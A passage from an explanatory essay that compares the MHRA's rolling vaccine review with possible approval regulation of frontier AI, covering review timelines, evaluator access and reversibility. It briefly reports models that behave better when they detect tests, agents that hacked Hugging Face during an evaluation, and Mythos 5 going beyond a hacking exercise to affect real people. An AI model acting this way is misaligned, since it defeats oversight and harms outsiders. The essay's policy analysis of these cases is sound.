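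By testing intermediate versions, the regulator can find faults in its own tests before they cause delays. It can also spot dangers early. If a half-trained model can already help someone break into a computer network, the developer has months to strengthen its safeguards. A reassuring result is much less useful, because more training may add the missing ability and post-training may change how the model behaves. The regulator therefore cannot carry over a pass from an earlier version, but it can decide in advance which final results it would accept, as the MHRA's experts did with the antibody data.

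If assessors waited until the model was finished and then did the tasks one at a time, they would need 135 days. With enough staff to do the first four tasks at the same time, they would need 40 days for the longest of these and 20 for the rest, or 60 in all. A rolling review would leave only the last 20 days, provided that the remaining checks on security, records and safeguards could be done during the final tests. In this example, extra staff would save 75 days and starting early would save another 40, though other figures would divide the saving differently. The delay caused by the review could be shorter than 20 days, because a careful developer would spend some of that time on its own final tests anyway.

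If there is a one-in-five chance that the final tests reveal a problem that takes 30 days to resolve, the average delay rises from 20 days to 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 26 days. A developer whose model has such a problem waits 50 days. The reviewer might also refuse approval, and the review would be of little use if that were impossible.

Approval would have to cover one exact version of the model, much as the MHRA's first permission covered one batch. Developers change their models often, so a full review of every update would soon use up the time saved. One possible answer is the "predetermined change control plan" that Tallon described to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Regulators already use such plans for medical software. When the regulator approves a product, it writes down how much the product may change. The developer can make improvements within those limits but must return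 to the regulator for anything beyond them. A small technical change to an AI model can have a large effect on its behaviour, so this would work only if the limits were set on things that can be measured, such as the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

### Proposals for frontier models

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is an early detailed design for approval regulation, in which a company may not release a product until a public authority has judged the required tests. The design covers only the largest AI projects. Scrutiny begins before training and continues after release, and the developer needs permission at two main points, before starting large-scale training and before deploying the model. Salvador says the main difficulties include the cost of the process and deciding what must be shown about a model before release.

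Requiring permission to train is the largest departure from the vaccine review, in which the MHRA made one decision, at the end. This requirement could prevent harm that occurs before release, such as the theft of a dangerous model, but it would add a wait before training. Early review could remove that wait only if the developer applied while still preparing the training run. A rolling review would take place between the permission to train and the decision on release, and would make the release decision faster.

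Later proposals have focused more on what developers must do than on when regulators would review it. Ritchie's regulator would enforce existing promises. In October 2026 the American developer Anthropic proposed a law to US lawmakers. Its spokesperson, quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, be open with the public about the findings, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain a strong security programme. A regulator running a rolling review would want much the same evidence, but would need it before the model was finished.

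That early access creates a problem Ritchie discusses in a different setting. Companies may stop sharing their worries with the AI Security Institute if a regulator can use the information against them. Ritchie would keep the two bodies separate and limit what passes between them. That separation would be harder to maintain in a rolling review, because the same body reads the unflattering early results and makes the decision. The MHRA had both roles when it reviewed BioNTech's vaccine, and BioNTech had a strong reason to answer its questions because it could not sell the vaccine in Britain without permission.

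### The nearest existing practice

Health regulators have come closest to reviewing AI in stages, though for much narrower products. The MHRA's AI Airlock, which now has funding for several years, is a sandbox in which developers and the agency work out how to regulate new medical software. Its second phase includes TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts notes for a clinician to check. DSIT says the project will look at how developers can keep improving such tools without excessive bureaucracy or risk to patients. Like a rolling review, the Airlock gives the regulator an early view of a technology, but it mainly helps the regulator decide what the rules should be.

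That knowledge can also save time, because a faster review does not help a company that doesn't know whether it needs approval. Willetts describes confusion over when note-taking software counts as a medical device, with NHS England giving a stricter account than the MHRA.

The MHRA set up a national commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025 to settle questions of this kind. Before it finished, Tallon expected it to recommend more monitoring after release, more attention to the hospitals and professionals who use a product, and a fairer weighing of the harm of withholding a useful tool. In October 2026 the UK accepted 44 proposals on health AI. The emphasis on monitoring suits software, which, unlike a pill, can record data on its own performance. But it also leaves some of the checking until patients are already exposed, whereas a rolling review does as much as possible beforehand.

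Utah has gone furthest in granting AI systems permission in stages as evidence comes in. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had begun a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

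The arithmetic used for the vaccine trial applies here too. If the system made a serious error in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 500 would be 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If there were no serious errors in 500 patients, a true rate above about 0.6% would be unlikely, but a lower rate would remain plausible. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a doctor can correct them. For a product whose rare failures could be catastrophic, a regulator would need other evidence before it loosened its checks.

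## Where does the comparison between vaccines and AI fail?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what makes drug approval work and whether frontier AI meets the same conditions. They think the worst mismatches are the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing test requirements. They stress that these mismatches don't prove approval is impossible, since medicines regulation took most of a century to develop.

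### Measuring the risk

The vaccine trial had one main outcome, cases of Covid-19, and three regulators could check the result. Safety was harder to establish, but drug assessors know where most safety problems come from. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which scientists have standard measurements and extensive past research.

A general-purpose model can write software, advise patients or help plan a crime, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Testers therefore look for the dangers they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas a vaccine works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of its own models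 lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A regulator can still ask for a randomised trial on one danger at a time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of 153 novices to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. After eight weeks of work in a real laboratory without instruction, four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group had completed the three core tasks.

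Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helps novices succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps.

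The models also changed during the trial. Participants in the AI group received access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do. A rolling review would let assessors read the results soon after the last session instead of waiting for publication, but it could not shorten the eight weeks in the laboratory.

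When outcomes are slow to appear, drug regulators often accept a substitute they can measure earlier, such as tumour growth instead of survival. Benchmark scores could play that role for AI. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that biology benchmarks may exaggerate how much a model helps beginners, and a regulator could tolerate that error because it leads to too much caution. But models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

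### A product that keeps changing

The MHRA's laboratory tested every batch of the vaccine because manufacturing varies. AI is easier to regulate in that respect because copies of a model's weights are identical. An inspector with access to the company's computers could check that the company was running the approved version.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a business can deliberately change what an AI model does by training it further or by altering the software around it, for example to let it search the web or run programs. That business is often not the developer, and it may lack the expertise and inside information to test the result. These changes also make it harder for regulators to learn from experience, because they may not be able to combine reports about thousands of differently modified models as they can reports from thousands of patients who took the same medicine.

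Developers replace their own models quickly too. METR published a summary of its tests on Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and 84 days later it published one for the next version, Mythos 5.1. A study that took as long as Hong and colleagues' would span almost three such intervals.

One solution is for the regulator to approve a combination of weights, safeguards and tools, and let the developer make small changes under the kind of change control plan that Tallon described. The regulator could test the model with the most powerful tools that customers are likely to attach and extend the approval to weaker ones. This would work best where the developer hosts the model and controls what connects to it. The regulator would still have to guess about tools built after the approval.

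### Harm before release

Many experimental medicines fail and then sit on a shelf, where they pose little danger. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI is different because someone could steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. A model can also do damage while its developer is testing it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that some of these agents were running on an internal model.

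The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard. A rolling review requires a regulator to start testing early, so the regulator would also face the risks that come with early testing.

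A decision at the point of release would not cover any model that a developer keeps for itself. Anthropic's August report assessed its models up to 15 July 2026. On that date, its most capable model was available only inside the company.

Medicines law, however, involves more than one decision. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to study an experimental drug in people, long before it asks to sell the drug. The AI equivalent would be a permit for training or for dangerous tests, with rules on isolation and monitoring. Salvador's design already includes permission to train.

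In its June progress report, METR (2026) considers regular risk assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual review of one model at its public release, at least for the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions (misalignment). A rolling review comes closer to such assessments than a single application does, but it still ends with a decision about one product.

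Either remedy requires the regulator to know who is training large models. Carpenter and Ezell think companies supplying computing power could reveal the biggest training runs. Developers could still move to countries with weaker rules, so this would work well only with international cooperation.

### Who can refuse?

The MHRA could ask BioNTech for missing data and refuse permission until it had what it needed. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to refuse reinforce each other. A company also tries to keep a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next product. This pressure weakens once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 follow-up commitments that companies made for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them.

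No regulator in Britain or the United States has this combination of powers over frontier developers. METR does some of the work of an assessor, but its work with Anthropic depended heavily on the company's consent. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to test Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary.

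METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's safety arguments. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said of the February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The reviewers' main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, not that the safeguards or training were good. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any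 part of it, but made no cuts.

The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning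 threshold.

Secrecy matters more in AI oversight than it did for the vaccine. A medicines regulator can act on evidence that the public never sees, so a company gains little by keeping that evidence out of the published report. METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade others to act, and they have less reason to act on a conclusion when Anthropic has removed the evidence behind it.

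Anthropic's chief executive compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Soon afterwards, in September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The new access does not answer this objection, because it still depends on Anthropic's agreement. Bank supervision also operates on a much larger scale. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, although they had far more companies to watch.

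Current laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that New York will, from January 2027, require reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, but developers do not need permission to release one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin that a draft bill from Anthropic would make it very hard for the US federal government to block a model.

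Legislators could remove this objection by giving a regulator powers like the MHRA's. METR's reviews suggest that the regulator could make good use of those powers, since outsiders with access to the evidence have found real weaknesses in a developer's case.

### The cost of waiting

In December 2020 a regulator could put a rough number on the harm of delay. Vaccines averted an estimated 127,500 deaths in England by 24 September 2021, or about 440 a day from the start of vaccination. A one-day delay would have caused fewer deaths than this average, because factories would have kept making doses and the health service could have caught up. Even so, the harm was plainly great enough to justify moving staff from other work.

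Some AI products allow a similar calculation. Suppose a tool finds one more treatable cancer in every 2,000 scans, and hospitals would use it on 10,000 scans a day. Each day without the tool, hospitals would miss five treatable cancers that it could have caught. These figures are invented, but a trial could supply real ones.

A new frontier model rarely has as clear a benefit as the vaccine did. If a regulator holds the model back for a month, most users can carry on with the previous one, whereas nobody had an earlier Covid vaccine to fall back on. The new model might help security teams find software flaws before criminals do, but it might also help the criminals, so the regulator would have to weigh both effects. Developers also fear that a delay would let rivals get ahead, but this matters much less to the public than to the company, unless the rival is more reckless or operates outside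 the regulator's reach.

The lack of urgency makes the vaccine a poor precedent for hurrying, but it also makes a review easier to defend. If a month's wait does little harm, the 20 days in the earlier worked example are worth spending to catch a serious fault. The tests may cost more than the wait. Carpenter and Ezell say the main expense of approval regulation is the experiments before the decision, which a rolling review does not make cheaper.

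### Taking a product back

Health officials can stop giving a vaccine within a day, but they cannot remove it from people who have already received it. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, or block one dangerous type of request and leave the rest of the service running. This difference is a good argument for a lighter review before release and for the repeated checks that Tallon prefers.

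Withdrawing a product depends on someone noticing the problem in time. The MHRA needed weeks to recognise the clots that followed the AstraZeneca vaccine, even though patients arrived in hospital with unusual symptoms. People who misuse an AI model have reason to hide what they are doing. Withdrawal also becomes harder once hospitals and businesses rely on the model, and it does not undo a theft or attack the model has already helped with.

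None of these controls exists once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy, and a skilled user can often remove the safeguards with further training. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. In either case, regulators have to rely entirely on the review before release, which has to consider the model without its safeguards.

A regulator could require the developer to host the model for several months before publishing the weights, then decide separately whether to allow publication. Monitoring during that period would show what people tried to do with the model, but not what they could do once they removed the safeguards. The regulator would have to test that separately, in stricter isolation than the AI Security Institute used for Mythos 5.

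### A narrow tool and a frontier model

The six objections apply very unevenly to different kinds of AI. The table compares a frontier model with a tool that only looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays.

| | Chest X-ray tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Assessors compare its readings with confirmed diagnoses | Assessors test known dangers one by one, without a complete list |
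| Stability | It has one task, and updates can stay within agreed limits | New versions appear often, and customers add their own tools |
| Harm before release | Low if doctors make the decisions during trials | Possible during training and testing, or through theft |
| Power to refuse | Existing device rules provide for assessment before sale | No British or American regulator has to approve release |
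| Urgency | A trial can show what each day of delay costs patients | The benefit is hard to estimate, and users have the previous model |
| Reversibility | Hospitals can go back to human readers | The developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

The X-ray tool is in one way easier to assess than the vaccine, because researchers can test it on old scans without putting patients at risk. If a tool makes no serious errors in *n* representative cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 scans with no serious errors, and a large hospital archive could supply that many. The result may not hold in a hospital with different scanners or patients, so the tool would still need monitoring after approval.

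The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for a frontier model. It depends on future cases resembling the test cases, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep looking for the rare request that gets past its safeguards, and can then repeat it and tell others. A model could pass 30,000 ordinary tests, and its safeguards could still fail every time against the people the regulator is most worried about.

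Many medical products now have features from both columns. For example, a developer can build a note-taking tool for doctors on a general-purpose model that another company trained and may update. The MHRA could judge how accurate the notes are, much as it would judge the X-ray tool, but it would have to rely on the other company for information about the underlying model.
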